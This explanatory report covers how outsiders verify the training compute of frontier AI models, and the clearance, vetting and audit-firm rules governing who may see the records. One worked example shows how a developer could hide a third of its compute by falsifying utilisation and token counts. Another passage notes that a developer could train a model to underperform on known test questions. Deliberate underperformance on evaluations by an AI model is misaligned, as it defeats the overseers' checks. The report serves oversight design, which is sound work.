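# Security clearances and need-to-know access for people who verify frontier AI training

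## What checking a compute claim requires people to see

A security clearance is a government's decision that a person is eligible to see classified information up to a given level. Need to know is a separate decision that an eligible person requires a particular item for a particular task. Governments created both to protect state secrets. They have become relevant to the training of large AI models because some AI law now depends on how much computation a developer used to train its model, which outsiders cannot easily work out.

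A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so could pose systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents, among other duties. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) defend compute as a measure partly because a developer can estimate it before training starts and outside experts can check it.

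A compute claim is a developer's statement of how much computation it used in training, or of a limit that it stayed under. The developer may be a company or a state body, and a verifier is anyone, official or private, who checks the claim. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the job into confirming that the declared uses of computing power were what the developer says they were and confirming that there were no undeclared uses. A verifier looking for undeclared training has to see more, because they must also account for chips that had nothing to do with the claim.

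### Two ways to calculate training compute

The hardware calculation starts from the machines:

training compute = chips × peak operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips reached. It is always below 100%, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, would perform 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds). That is about thirty times the EU threshold.

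The model calculation starts from the model and its data. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and they store what they have learned in adjustable numbers called parameters. For a dense transformer, the standard design in the form where every parameter takes part in processing every token, the rule of thumb is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

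*ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for research on how models improve with scale, explains the 6. For each token, the forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, takes about two operations per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about four more. Training a model with 10¹² parameters on 52 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × 10¹² × 5.2 × 10¹³ operations, or 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which matches the figure calculated from the chips.

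The European Commission's (2025) AI Act guidelines include both approaches in an annex. Developers may use either if the estimate is accurate to within 30%, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. In the example, that margin runs from about 2.2 to 4.0 × 10²⁶.

The two calculations share almost no inputs. Chip count, chip type, utilisation and dates describe a data centre, so a verifier could learn them without finding out how big the model is. Learning the parameter and token counts, which describe the model's design, wouldn't require a visit to the data centre. The hardware figures may not even have to come from the developer. Erben and colleagues point out that a compute provider, such as a cloud company that rents out the chips, could potentially verify usage without access to proprietary information.

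Utilisation is the weakest input in the hardware calculation. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a pair of language models, applies the EU method to a run of about 88,000 GPU-hours and arrives at 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP. That estimate uses utilisation values measured while training the smaller model, and is 2.2 times what a flat assumption of 30% would have given. A verifier who has counted the chips and the days but takes utilisation on trust knows only the maximum possible compute, which in the worked example is 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

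On the model side, the factor of 6 is only approximate. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates the carbon emissions of AI training, gives its usual range as 5 to 8, which would put the example's training compute anywhere between 2.6 and 4.2 × 10²⁶. *ScAn-Bench* uses a longer, more exact formula that replaces the parameter count with the number of layers, their width, the sequence length and the vocabulary size. To use it, the verifier must see architectural details that the developer would rather keep secret. This problem is worse for mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their parameters for each token, because the formula must then count only the active parameters, as *Thomson* notes. If the model in the example used a tenth of its parameters per token, its training compute would fall to 3.1 × 10²⁵.

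The EU's compute total includes synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as well as the main training run, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Each added stage has its own job records and token count.

Erben and colleagues suggest comparing the two calculations as one way to verify a declared figure. This catches mistakes and careless lies but does less against a developer that controls every input. Suppose the developer in the example wanted to hide a third of its compute. It could report 27% utilisation instead of 40%, and 35 trillion tokens instead of 52 trillion, and both calculations would give 2.1 × 10²⁶. Counting the chips or checking the dates would not expose this. The verifier would need the records behind the utilisation figure or the token count, which raises the problem of access.

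### Six kinds of material, from least to most sensitive

The items below are ordered by a judgement about how much a rival would gain from each, for a developer that keeps its models closed. The order won't hold in every case. For example, the wiring plan of an unusual cluster may well be worth more to a competitor than a token count.

1. Cluster layout and chip inventory. The inventory lists how many chips of which type sit where. The layout describes how they connect. Together they tell a rival how much capacity the developer has, roughly what it spent, and how it made so many chips work as one machine. The check needs the inventory. It needs the layout only in outline, to establish which chips could have worked together on one run. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think inspectors could start counting chips and installing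 cameras immediately, given physical access to the data centres. What the check does not need is the engineering underneath, and a criminal case gives some idea of what that is worth. In March 2024 a federal grand jury indicted a Google engineer over more than 500 confidential files, and Silicon Valley Daily's *Google Engineer Charged With Sending AI Secrets to China* (2024) describes the technology at issue as the building blocks of Google's supercomputing data centres, including the software that assigns tasks to chips. Prosecutors alleged that he showed investors in Beijing a document about Google's platform which read, "We just need to replicate and upgrade it", as quoted in CBS News' *U.S. charges Chinese national with stealing AI trade secrets from Google*.

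2. Power and job logs. Job logs record which task ran on which chips and when; power logs record how much electricity the site drew. A rival could read off them when a large run started, how often it failed, and perhaps when to expect the next product. The check needs them, since they support both the seconds and the utilisation in the hardware calculation. Power data alone is weak evidence. Scher and Thiergart expect that telling one kind of work from another by power draw will be difficult when a well-resourced state is trying to disguise it, and they think temporary access to the code would help, which of course means seeing more. The search for undeclared training also makes the logs a much bigger disclosure than they first appear. A site with 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours in a year, and the run in the example used 216 million of them. The remainder would be enough for three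 more runs of that size, so the verifier has to see some account of it, including customer traffic and unrelated research.

3. Training configuration. This is the full set of choices that define a run. *ReplayAudit* (2026), on auditing fine-tuning jobs by re-running parts of them, shows how long the list gets even for a small model of 1.5 billion parameters: batch size, sequence length, the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters), the learning rate and how it declines, the random seeds, the numerical settings of the chips. At the frontier the configuration also covers how the developer split the work across thousands of chips. A rival who had it could skip a great many expensive experiments. The model calculation needs one number from it, the count of active parameters. An audit that repeats part of the training needs nearly all of it.

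4. Dataset size and token counts. The check needs the number of tokens that the model processed, which is larger than the dataset if the developer went through some of the data more than once. Next to a parameter count, this tells a rival how the developer chose to divide its budget between a bigger model and more data. Many developers publish the size of the dataset anyway. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, examined 41 releases of models with openly available weights and found that 37 disclosed data size to the standard they applied. Only three did so for the mix of subject domains in the data, and two for the mix of languages. The sample leaves out closed models, whose developers may well say less. Still, it suggests that the recipe is the guarded part, and the compute check has no use for the recipe. The same audit found only two releases that met the criterion for reporting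 final training compute. Some of the others gave GPU-hours or a compute budget without enough detail on method or training stage, so even fairly open developers leave a verifier something to ask for.

5. Checkpoints and optimizer states. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model partway through training. The optimizer state holds the running averages that the training algorithm uses to decide its next adjustment. A rival who obtained both, along with the configuration and the data, could carry on the run from that point and keep most of what the developer had paid for. Neither calculation needs them. They matter when a verifier re-runs a sample of the declared work to see whether it produces the declared result, because a repeat of day 60 has to start from the model as it stood on day 59. Scher and Thiergart would have this happen in a data centre that all parties trust not to leak, and they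 call such a facility a tall order.

6. Final weights. The weights are the learned values of the parameters, and with the architecture they make up the working model. Whoever copies them has the product without the cost of training it. A trillion parameters stored at two bytes each fill two terabytes, which fits on a drive the size of a hand. The compute calculation never uses their values. A verifier may have some reason to deal with them when the question is whether the declared run really produced the model that the developer sells, but that is a question about the model's identity, and its size in FLOP is already settled by then.

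A handful of numbers from items 1 to 4 is therefore enough for both calculations. Verifiers want to see more when they doubt the numbers, and the better tests of whether the numbers are true require access closer to item 5. Baker and colleagues describe devices that would intercept the traffic between chips, and they say any such scheme has to protect models, data and code from theft. Secure computation might ease this conflict between checking and secrecy. For example, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes tamper-proof processors that would report the compute used while keeping the chip's data encrypted. Many of these technologies do not exist yet, so for now a person usually has to see the records.

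### Trade secrets, export-controlled technology and classified information

Three bodies of law can restrict who those eyes belong to, and people often run them together.

A trade secret is information that has commercial value because competitors do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. People need the owner's permission to see it, which normally comes with a contract, but they do not need a government's permission. The Google engineer was charged with four counts of theft of trade secrets.

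Export-controlled technology is technical information or source code that the government restricts foreign persons from receiving, broadly because of what it helps someone to develop, produce or use. An owner who is willing to share it may still need a licence. In US law, a foreign person is anyone who is not a citizen, a permanent resident or a protected person such as a refugee, and the restriction can apply to a conversation within the United States.

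Classified information is information that a government owns, produces or controls and has formally marked as damaging to national security if disclosed. It is the only one of the three for which access depends on a security clearance. A company's training records do not become classified merely because they are valuable or because officials call the technology vital to the nation.

| Item | Usual protection | Where export control may come in |
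|---|---|---|
| Cluster layout and chip inventory | Trade secret | Design data for advanced chips and computers |
| Power and job logs | Trade secret | Seldom |
| Training configuration | Trade secret | Source code, or settings that count as controlled technology |
| Dataset size and token counts | Trade secret, if not already public | Seldom |
| Checkpoints and optimizer states | Trade secret | Any rule in force on model weights |
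| Final weights | Trade secret, unless the developer has released them | Any rule in force on model weights |

The table has no column for classification because that depends on whose project it is. In a commercial laboratory today, usually none of the six items will be classified. All six could be if a company trained a model under a classified contract, or if a government ran the training itself. Scher and Thiergart write with such a future in mind, where states play a major part in AI development.

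### Trust, legality and need

Whoever grants access has to decide separately whether the person is trustworthy, whether the law allows disclosure to them, and whether they need this item for this check.

A retired intelligence officer with a top-secret clearance joins a team checking the run in the example. A government has investigated her past and found her reliable, which is good evidence that she can be trusted, and because she is a citizen, export law doesn't restrict what she can see. But her clearance gives her no right to a private company's files, and her task doesn't require the weights. Her colleague, a foreign engineer with a spotless record at an audit firm, may need the training configuration more than she does. If he isn't a permanent resident and the configuration counts as controlled technology, the developer cannot simply hand it to him, however much it trusts him. A third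 member of the team, who is a trusted citizen, counts chips. He needs the number of chips and a list of their serial numbers, so there is no reason to give him the network diagrams.

Trust tends to get the most attention of the three, perhaps because vetting is the most familiar procedure. Trust is also the hardest to be sure of, even for a company's own staff.

### The recording device at OpenAI

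In October 2026 federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) summarises the complaint. The engineer, a Saudi national, had worked there since July 2025. On about 30 September OpenAI staff found an audio recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port on the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Its contents were encrypted. OpenAI concluded that it had been there since about 28 September. Camera footage allegedly placed the engineer near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to enter it or join its meetings, which often dealt with proprietary research, product plans, technical progress and the company's dealings with government.

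OpenAI dismissed him. It said it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data, according to the Associated Press' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*.

These are allegations, and the wider story around them has since become less certain. The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* reported that in October prosecutors argued against bail by citing his frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who had tried to recruit him for a Saudi AI initiative. They later said they knew of no evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reports that the judge then ordered his release on a $1 million bond. At the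 same hearing, a prosecutor said investigators had found 540 recordings on one of his devices, dozens of them of OpenAI meetings, and trade-secret material on his computer. He has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

Whatever a jury decides, the company did find a recorder in the room, and the person it suspects already had a badge. The prosecution also fits the legal categories above fairly well. The charge concerns eavesdropping, and the secrets belonged to a company, although the Director of National Intelligence spoke of safeguarding American intellectual property from foreign threats.

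Having a verifier in the executive meeting room would be awkward because conversation there could cover several of the six items at once, along with strategy unrelated to compute. Some proposals would place outside assessors inside a developer with access resembling an employee's. Even an entirely honest verifier with that access would have no more business in that room than the engineer did, because neither calculation uses numbers that have to be gathered there.

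## How governments vet individuals for access to secrets

Governments investigate people before giving them access to state secrets and keep checking them afterwards. The United States classifies secrets as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on whether their disclosure could cause damage, serious damage or exceptionally grave damage to national security. Intelligence agencies also keep some material, called sensitive compartmented information (SCI), in separate compartments. A "TS/SCI" clearance combines a Top Secret clearance with eligibility for those compartments, but the holder still needs approval for each one.

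### An engineer at CAISI

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models for the Commerce Department. The administration recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, but its job notices use the old name.

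Whether NIST's engineers need a clearance depends on the job. One notice, for an expert to assess how well AI models carry out cyberattacks, requires applicants to already hold a TS/SCI clearance because the work involves immediate access to classified intelligence. Another, for engineers to study how attackers hijack AI agents, listed a suitability check, a drug test and a financial disclosure form but no clearance. Citizenship is a separate condition. NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*, a December 2025 notice, required it for a research scientist who would evaluate AI systems in real-world use. An engineer checking a compute claim would work mostly from company records, so her job would be more like the second or third of these than the first.

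Suppose a CAISI engineer moves to a role that does need a top-secret clearance. She grew up in Hangzhou and became a US citizen at 30. She worked for four years at an American AI company and still owns shares in it. Her parents live in China.

She can't apply for a clearance on her own. The department must decide that her position requires one and then sponsor her. She fills in Standard Form 86, a questionnaire of well over a hundred pages about her homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, travel, debts, drug use and police record. Lying on it is a crime and often harms an applicant more than the truth would have.

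The level of clearance determines the depth of the investigation. Under the US government's five-tier system, which is being merged into three tiers, a Secret clearance requires a Tier 3 investigation, in which investigators mostly check records. Top Secret requires Tier 5, in which they also interview the applicant and people who know the applicant. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out most of these investigations for the federal government.

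An adjudicator then applies the 13 guidelines in Security Executive Agent Directive 4, which took effect in 2017. They cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, criminal conduct, the handling of protected information, outside activities and the use of information technology. Each guideline lists circumstances that raise a concern and others that may reduce it. The adjudicator weighs all of these together to predict whether the applicant can be trusted with secrets, an approach the directive calls the whole-person concept. Any remaining doubt must be resolved in favour of national security. If the applicant also needs access to sensitive compartmented information (SCI), an intelligence agency makes a further decision.

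After that she signs a nondisclosure agreement and enters continuous vetting, in which automated searches of criminal, financial and other records check for new problems. This replaces the reinvestigation that people with Top Secret clearances used to undergo every five years. She must also report foreign travel and close foreign contacts.

### Foreign relatives, second passports and laboratory shares

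Her parents matter under guideline B, which covers foreign influence. Having relatives abroad doesn't disqualify her, but the adjudicator has to judge whether the relationship creates a heightened risk that someone could pressure, manipulate or induce her. Parents in Hangzhou are a harder case than parents in Toronto, because the Chinese state is interested in American AI and can put pressure on people who live under it. She can point to long-standing ties in the United States that make her likely to put its interests first, though this is hard to prove or disprove. Many people on a frontier AI team may have families like hers, and their past conduct won't show which of them would give in to a threat.

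Guideline C, on foreign preference, covers things she has done, such as acquiring another citizenship or failing to disclose a foreign passport. Dual citizenship alone isn't disqualifying. The adjudicator needs evidence that it conflicts with US interests or that she tried to hide it. China does not recognise dual nationality, so the question may not arise for her, but a colleague from Canada or France could well have kept their original passport.

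The guidelines cover her shares less well. Guideline B covers substantial financial interests in a foreign country or a foreign-owned business. Guideline F is mainly about debt and unexplained wealth, and guideline L deals with outside work that conflicts with a person's security duties. A large holding in an American AI company would ordinarily fall outside all three, yet it is the most obvious reason to doubt her if she is checking that company's compute claim or a competitor's.

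Conflict-of-interest law fills much of this gap. A federal criminal statute bars officials, with some exemptions, from taking part in matters that would affect their own finances. Both of NIST's security notices require a confidential financial disclosure within 30 days of starting work and annually after that. The engineer would probably have to sell the shares or stay off the case. These rules apply regardless of her clearance, and a developer that saw only the clearance would not learn of the conflict.

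The guidelines also don't cover whether she might join a rival laboratory next year, which a developer may worry about at least as much as espionage. While she is a federal employee, the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for her to disclose the developer's confidential business information without authority, whether or not she has a clearance.

### The wait for a clearance

Congress set a goal in 2004 that agencies should decide 90% of applications in an average of 60 days. According to official figures from late 2024, top-secret cases for contractors took roughly eight months and secret cases took four to five. Those figures are now two years old, and DCSA, the clearance agency, says it has since found ways to speed up. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, June 2026) quotes an official who said the agency was trying to have AI make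 "little tiny decisions" and bring them up to a human. But faster steps within a case may not get anyone to work sooner if the case then waits for an interview or an adjudicator.

Three months later, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks, still had roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance (DiMolfetta, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*, 2026). Clearance thus remained a bottleneck at an agency with an important part in reviewing frontier models, though the figure doesn't show how long each prospective hire had waited.

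An eight-month wait would matter a great deal for a compute check. The example run in the previous section lasted 90 days, so an official who applied for a clearance on its first day would be ready about five months after it ended. This helps explain why NIST wanted someone who already had a clearance for its cyberattack post. For a job protecting its own research from theft, NIST asked only that candidates be able to obtain and maintain TS/SCI.

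### British and European vetting

Britain starts with the Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS), an employment check that covers identity, recent work history, the right to work and unspent criminal convictions. It isn't formally a clearance. A Security Check (SC) adds a credit check and a search of Security Service records, and allows regular access to material marked SECRET. Developed Vetting (DV) is for frequent, unsupervised access to TOP SECRET material, and involves a long interview, a closer look at the person's finances and conversations with referees. Vetting staff usually expect about five years' residence in Britain for SC and ten for DV, because they can't easily check time spent abroad.

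The UK AI Security Institute has advertised technical posts that require at least BPSS and are open to people of any nationality. It strongly preferred candidates eligible for a Counter-Terrorist Check, which sits between BPSS and SC, and said it would state any higher requirement in the job advertisement. A foreign engineer who could not apply for the CAISI research post might therefore get a similar one in London, but could still be kept from work that needs SC or DV if they had not lived in the UK long enough.

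The European Union relies on its member states to vet officials who need information marked CONFIDENTIEL UE/EU CONFIDENTIAL or higher. A national security authority, usually in the official's own country, investigates the official, and the Commission then decides whether to authorise access. For the lowest marking, RESTREINT UE/EU RESTRICTED, a security briefing and a need to know are enough.

The EU AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, has hired many of its technology specialists as contract staff, who must normally be EU citizens. The Act gives them access to developers' records, and Article 78 requires them to protect trade secrets and source code. They need a clearance only if the file also contains classified information. This arrangement suits the material, but a developer might reasonably want to know who will read its training configuration, and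 a duty of confidentiality does not replace a background check.

| | United States | United Kingdom | EU institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check for ordinary staff | Suitability investigation | BPSS | Recruitment checks |
| Regular access to secret material | Secret clearance | SC | Commission authorisation after national vetting |
| Regular access to top-secret material | Top Secret clearance, with SCI eligibility for some intelligence | DV | Commission authorisation after national vetting |
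| Who investigates | Mostly DCSA | Mostly UK Security Vetting | National authorities |
| Non-citizens | Limited access in exceptional cases | Possible for some posts, usually with a residence condition | Staff are normally EU citizens |

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

In all three systems, an official can read a company's trade secrets without a clearance. But a US executive order has made clearances relevant to frontier AI by calling for a classified process to measure the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. President Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days to develop that process. The agencies also had to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.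 Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners.

An engineer could therefore have every record of a training run and still be unable to tell whether the model is covered. In the EU, anyone who knows a run's total training compute can compare it with the published threshold. The American test is about what a model can do, so knowing its training compute wouldn't be enough to tell whether it is covered. A classified compute threshold would create the same problem, because a verifier without a clearance could calculate the total but couldn't tell whether it exceeded the threshold.

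It is less clear how much the agencies will keep from developers. The order lets them share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". They could presumably tell an uncleared company that its model is covered without revealing the tests. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, expects companies that take part to learn their own scores, but thinks developers without clearances may not. The law firm Paul Weiss pointed out that the benchmarks might never become public.

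The voluntary framework, which sets out how companies take part, is also secret, though not necessarily classified. Officials had finished it by 3 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen its details before a White House briefing on 4 August. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* described it as confidential, a looser term than the classification level of the same name. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that outsiders did not know who had access to it.

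The order also requires appropriate protections against insider risk and intellectual property theft when the government receives a model. It does not specify a clearance level for the officials who handle the model.

### How well vetting predicts betrayal

Vetting has a statistical problem that better investigators can't entirely solve. Very few cleared people betray their government, so even a fairly accurate test will mostly flag innocent people. The US National Research Council worked through an example in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). It imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and a polygraph test set to catch 80% of spies. With the accuracy that the council assumed, which was more generous than it thought the evidence supported, the test would also flag about 16% of everyone else:

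spies flagged = 0.8 × 10 = 8

loyal employees flagged = 0.16 × 9,990 ≈ 1,598

Only one in 200 of the people flagged would be a spy. When the council made the test lenient enough to flag only about 40 loyal employees, eight of the ten spies passed.

Background investigations face the same low base rate, though there is no agreed accuracy figure for them to put into this calculation. Studies for the US Defense Department's personnel security research centre have found that most American spies turned to espionage after they had gained access, often following a personal crisis or grievance. An investigation done before access is granted can find debts, lies and undisclosed foreign ties, but it can't detect a grievance that develops later.

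Robert Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976, began spying for Soviet military intelligence in 1979, and continued to spy, with interruptions, until his arrest in February 2001. In 2003 the Justice Department's inspector general concluded that he had escaped detection because of long-standing failures in the FBI's counterintelligence work and a deeply flawed internal security programme, not because he was exceptionally cunning. The FBI had never given him a polygraph or required him to disclose his finances in detail. He also had wide access to its computer system, which he searched for signs that investigators suspected him. An earlier commission under William Webster, a former FBI director, had also found serious weaknesses in how the bureau controlled access to its secrets.

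Jack Teixeira, a computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard with a TS/SCI clearance, posted classified documents to an online chat group until his arrest in April 2023. He pleaded guilty and was sentenced to 15 years in prison. The Air Force inspector general found that colleagues had seen him looking at intelligence he had no need for and that supervisors had told him to stop. Some of them did not report everything they knew to security officials. The inspector general concluded that a full report could have cut the leaks short by several months. The unit had also blurred the idea of need to know by encouraging technical staff to attend intelligence briefings so they would understand why their work mattered.

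These two cases can't show how often vetting fails, because reviews like these are written after disasters. They don't cover would-be spies who were turned away or who saw the questionnaire and never applied. The reviews do show that both men could look at far more than their work required, and that Teixeira's supervisors had evidence that he was doing so. For a team checking a compute claim, logging which files each verifier opens might therefore help more than investigating each verifier's past in greater depth.

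### Fewer experts and less publication

Clearances narrow the choice of experts, and AI expertise is unusually international. MacroPolo's *Global AI Talent Tracker*, updated in 2024, covers researchers who had papers accepted at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2022. Of those working at US institutions, 38% took their first degree in China and 37% in the United States, so by this measure over 60% came from abroad. That figure overstates how many a citizenship rule would exclude, because some have since become citizens, and publishing researchers may not resemble the people who audit data centres. Still, it is hard to see how a government could recruit the best people while excluding or delaying so many of them.

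Even fewer people qualify for NIST's cyberattack post, which requires a current TS/SCI clearance and an understanding of both AI models and offensive hacking. The job notice cites a severe shortage of candidates in the occupation. The clearance requirement is justified for that post because the work draws on classified intelligence. Requiring the same clearance for a compute check, where the evidence belongs to a company, would shrink the pool of candidates for little benefit.

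*Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, 2026) argues that US laboratories can use risk-based vetting to protect national security and keep recruiting the world's best researchers. A government could vet verifiers the same way, with checks that depend on the person and the material instead of a flat rule about nationality. Adjudicators already assess relatives abroad case by case. But an engineer with parents in China would still face more suspicion than an equally honest one with parents in Ohio.

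People with access to SCI also agree to government review, before publication, of anything they write that might contain or draw on it. This duty lasts for life. The Supreme Court upheld a similar agreement in *Snepp v. United States* (1980), letting the government take a former CIA officer's book profits even though the government had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that the book contained no classified information. Reviewers may remove only classified material, and under the standard SCI agreement they must respond within 30 working days. For a researcher whose career depends on publishing quickly, the delay and possible disputes over what must be removed are good reasons to decline the clearance.

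Someone who has seen only trade secrets does not owe the government this lifelong duty, though a contract may restrict what they publish. Information can also be kept from the public without any such agreement. CAISI stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems in 2026, and Congress began asking why in August, according to the Associated Press.

### Losing a clearance

A clearance belongs to the government, which can revoke it. The leading case is *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan lost his job at a base that serviced nuclear submarines after the Navy denied him a clearance over his criminal record and past drinking. The Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could review whether the Navy had followed the required steps, but not whether the denial was right. The Court reasoned that decisions about trust are predictions that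 belong to the executive, and that officials "should err, if they must, on the side of denials".

Within the system, an employee can normally get written reasons, see much of the evidence, reply, and appeal to a panel. There is also a serious argument for leaving courts out, since a judge has no obvious way to assess whether a particular person will sell secrets in ten years. But this argument depends on the executive honestly trying to make that prediction.

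Events since 2025 have cast doubt on that assumption. In an April 2025 memorandum, President Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of CISA who had contradicted his claims about fraud in the 2020 election, and suspended clearances at SentinelOne, the cybersecurity company where Krebs then worked. In August, the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, revoked the clearances of 37 current and former officials, whom she accused of politicising intelligence. In December, however, a federal judge in Washington issued a preliminary order blocking the revocation of the clearance of Mark Zaid, a lawyer who has represented whistleblowers. Courts can therefore still consider some claims about retaliation and unfair procedure, even if they can't decide who deserves a clearance.

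Suppose the CAISI engineer needs a clearance for her job and finds that a politically favoured company has understated its compute by a third. An official who dislikes the finding can remove her from the case by suspending her clearance, and she will have trouble getting a court to look at the reasons. This worry is more than hypothetical because the center has no permanent head, and two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Britain offers outside review through its Security Vetting Appeals Panel, which is independent of the departments and can hear appeals from staff and contractors. However, the panel only makes recommendations and does not help people who are turned down for a first job.

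### Secret criteria and public debate

The last objection is about public scrutiny. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, argues that national security is taking over decisions about access to frontier AI. It accepts that the technology deserves attention from security agencies and that governments may legitimately ask to see a model. But it objects that the June order uses a classified threshold to decide which models the government sees first. Outsiders can't examine the threshold, and companies have no published standard to hold the government to. The paper contrasts this with the EU AI Office, whose powers to request documents and evaluate models are set out in a published law.

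RUSI also warns that companies negotiating alone will find it hard to refuse a "voluntary" request. The order rules out using its provisions to create a mandatory licence, but ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes a pattern, noting that OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 on 26 June at the government's request and that Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad release. The center is an advocacy group opposed to the administration, and the paper's author, Adam Conner, also wrote the *Lawfare* article on the unpublished framework, so the two pieces shouldn't count as independent opinions. The sequence of events supports him, but it can't prove that OpenAI would have been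 punished for refusing.

There is a good case for keeping the tests themselves secret. Hickok, who is otherwise critical of the order, acknowledges that classification stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. A developer that knew the exact questions could also train a model to do badly on them. Congressional committees can still examine classified programmes that the public cannot see, but Hickok objects that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies.

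Without revealing the tests, the government could publish who decides, what kinds of capability count, how a company can challenge the result, and how many models have crossed the threshold. The case for secrecy is even weaker for compute. A developer that learns the questions in a cyber test can cheat on it, but one that learns a FLOP limit still has to stay under it, declare that it has gone over, or lie about its total, which a verifier can check.

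## How private audit firms are cleared

Many verifiers will work for private firms, as financial auditors do. Clearing the individual engineers is not enough, because their background checks cover their debts and relatives but not the firm that employs them. The firm keeps copies of the engineers' findings on its own servers, its managers can ask to see their notes, and its owners can replace the managers or sell the business.

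The United States clears companies as well as people. A facility clearance is a government's decision that a company may hold or work with classified information. Until a firm has one, its employees can't see classified information while working for it, even if they hold personal clearances.

### Sponsors and key managers

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a government agency or a cleared contractor must sponsor a firm for clearance, and the firm cannot apply for itself. The firm must need classified information to meet a legitimate requirement of the US or a foreign government. It must also be organised under US law, be located in the United States and have a record of lawful business.

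Next, the government looks at who runs the firm. The most senior manager needs a personal clearance, and so do the facility security officer, who handles day-to-day protection, and the official responsible for insider threats. The last two must be US citizens. The government can require clearances for other key managers or let the firm formally exclude them from classified material. The government considers any parent company separately and may require it to have a clearance at the same level as the firm's or higher. The firm needs a further approval to store classified documents on its premises.

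The government grants a facility clearance for a particular job and can end it when the need ends. The firm can't use the clearance in advertising. The same part of the Code of Federal Regulations also bars it from requesting personal clearances to build a reserve of cleared staff. An agency may sponsor a limited clearance for one narrowly defined contract, but officials will confirm that clearance only to that agency. So even a cleared audit firm would struggle to use its clearance to reassure a commercial developer.

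A non-citizen employee can get limited access to classified information only if a contract urgently needs their unusual skills and no suitable citizen is readily available. That access never extends to Top Secret or intelligence information.

### An audit firm with a foreign parent

The government also reviews foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). A firm is under FOCI if a foreign interest has the power to direct its affairs in a way that could expose classified information or harm a classified contract. The firm reports its foreign ties on a form called SF 328. Officials consider, among other things, how much of the firm foreigners own, whether any of those owners is a foreign government, how sensitive the information is, and any record of espionage or illegal technology transfer. The 2025 version of the form, which the law firm Squire Patton Boggs describes as the first major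 change in recent memory, adds a supplement for key managers who hold roles with foreign entities.

Suppose the NSA wants an outside firm to check the compute of a model trained under a classified contract. It picks the American arm of a French audit group and sponsors it. The remedy depends on how much power the French group has over the firm:

| French group's position | Usual instrument | What the instrument does |
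|---|---|---|
| Owns 10%, cannot appoint a director | Board resolution | The board names the shareholder and certifies each year that it has no access to classified information |
| Owns 25%, can appoint a director | Security control agreement | At least one cleared US citizen joins the board as an outside director |
| Owns or controls the firm | Special security agreement | The group keeps a minority voice on the board, with cleared outside directors in place |
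| Owns or controls the firm | Proxy agreement or voting trust | Cleared US citizens take over the group's voting rights |

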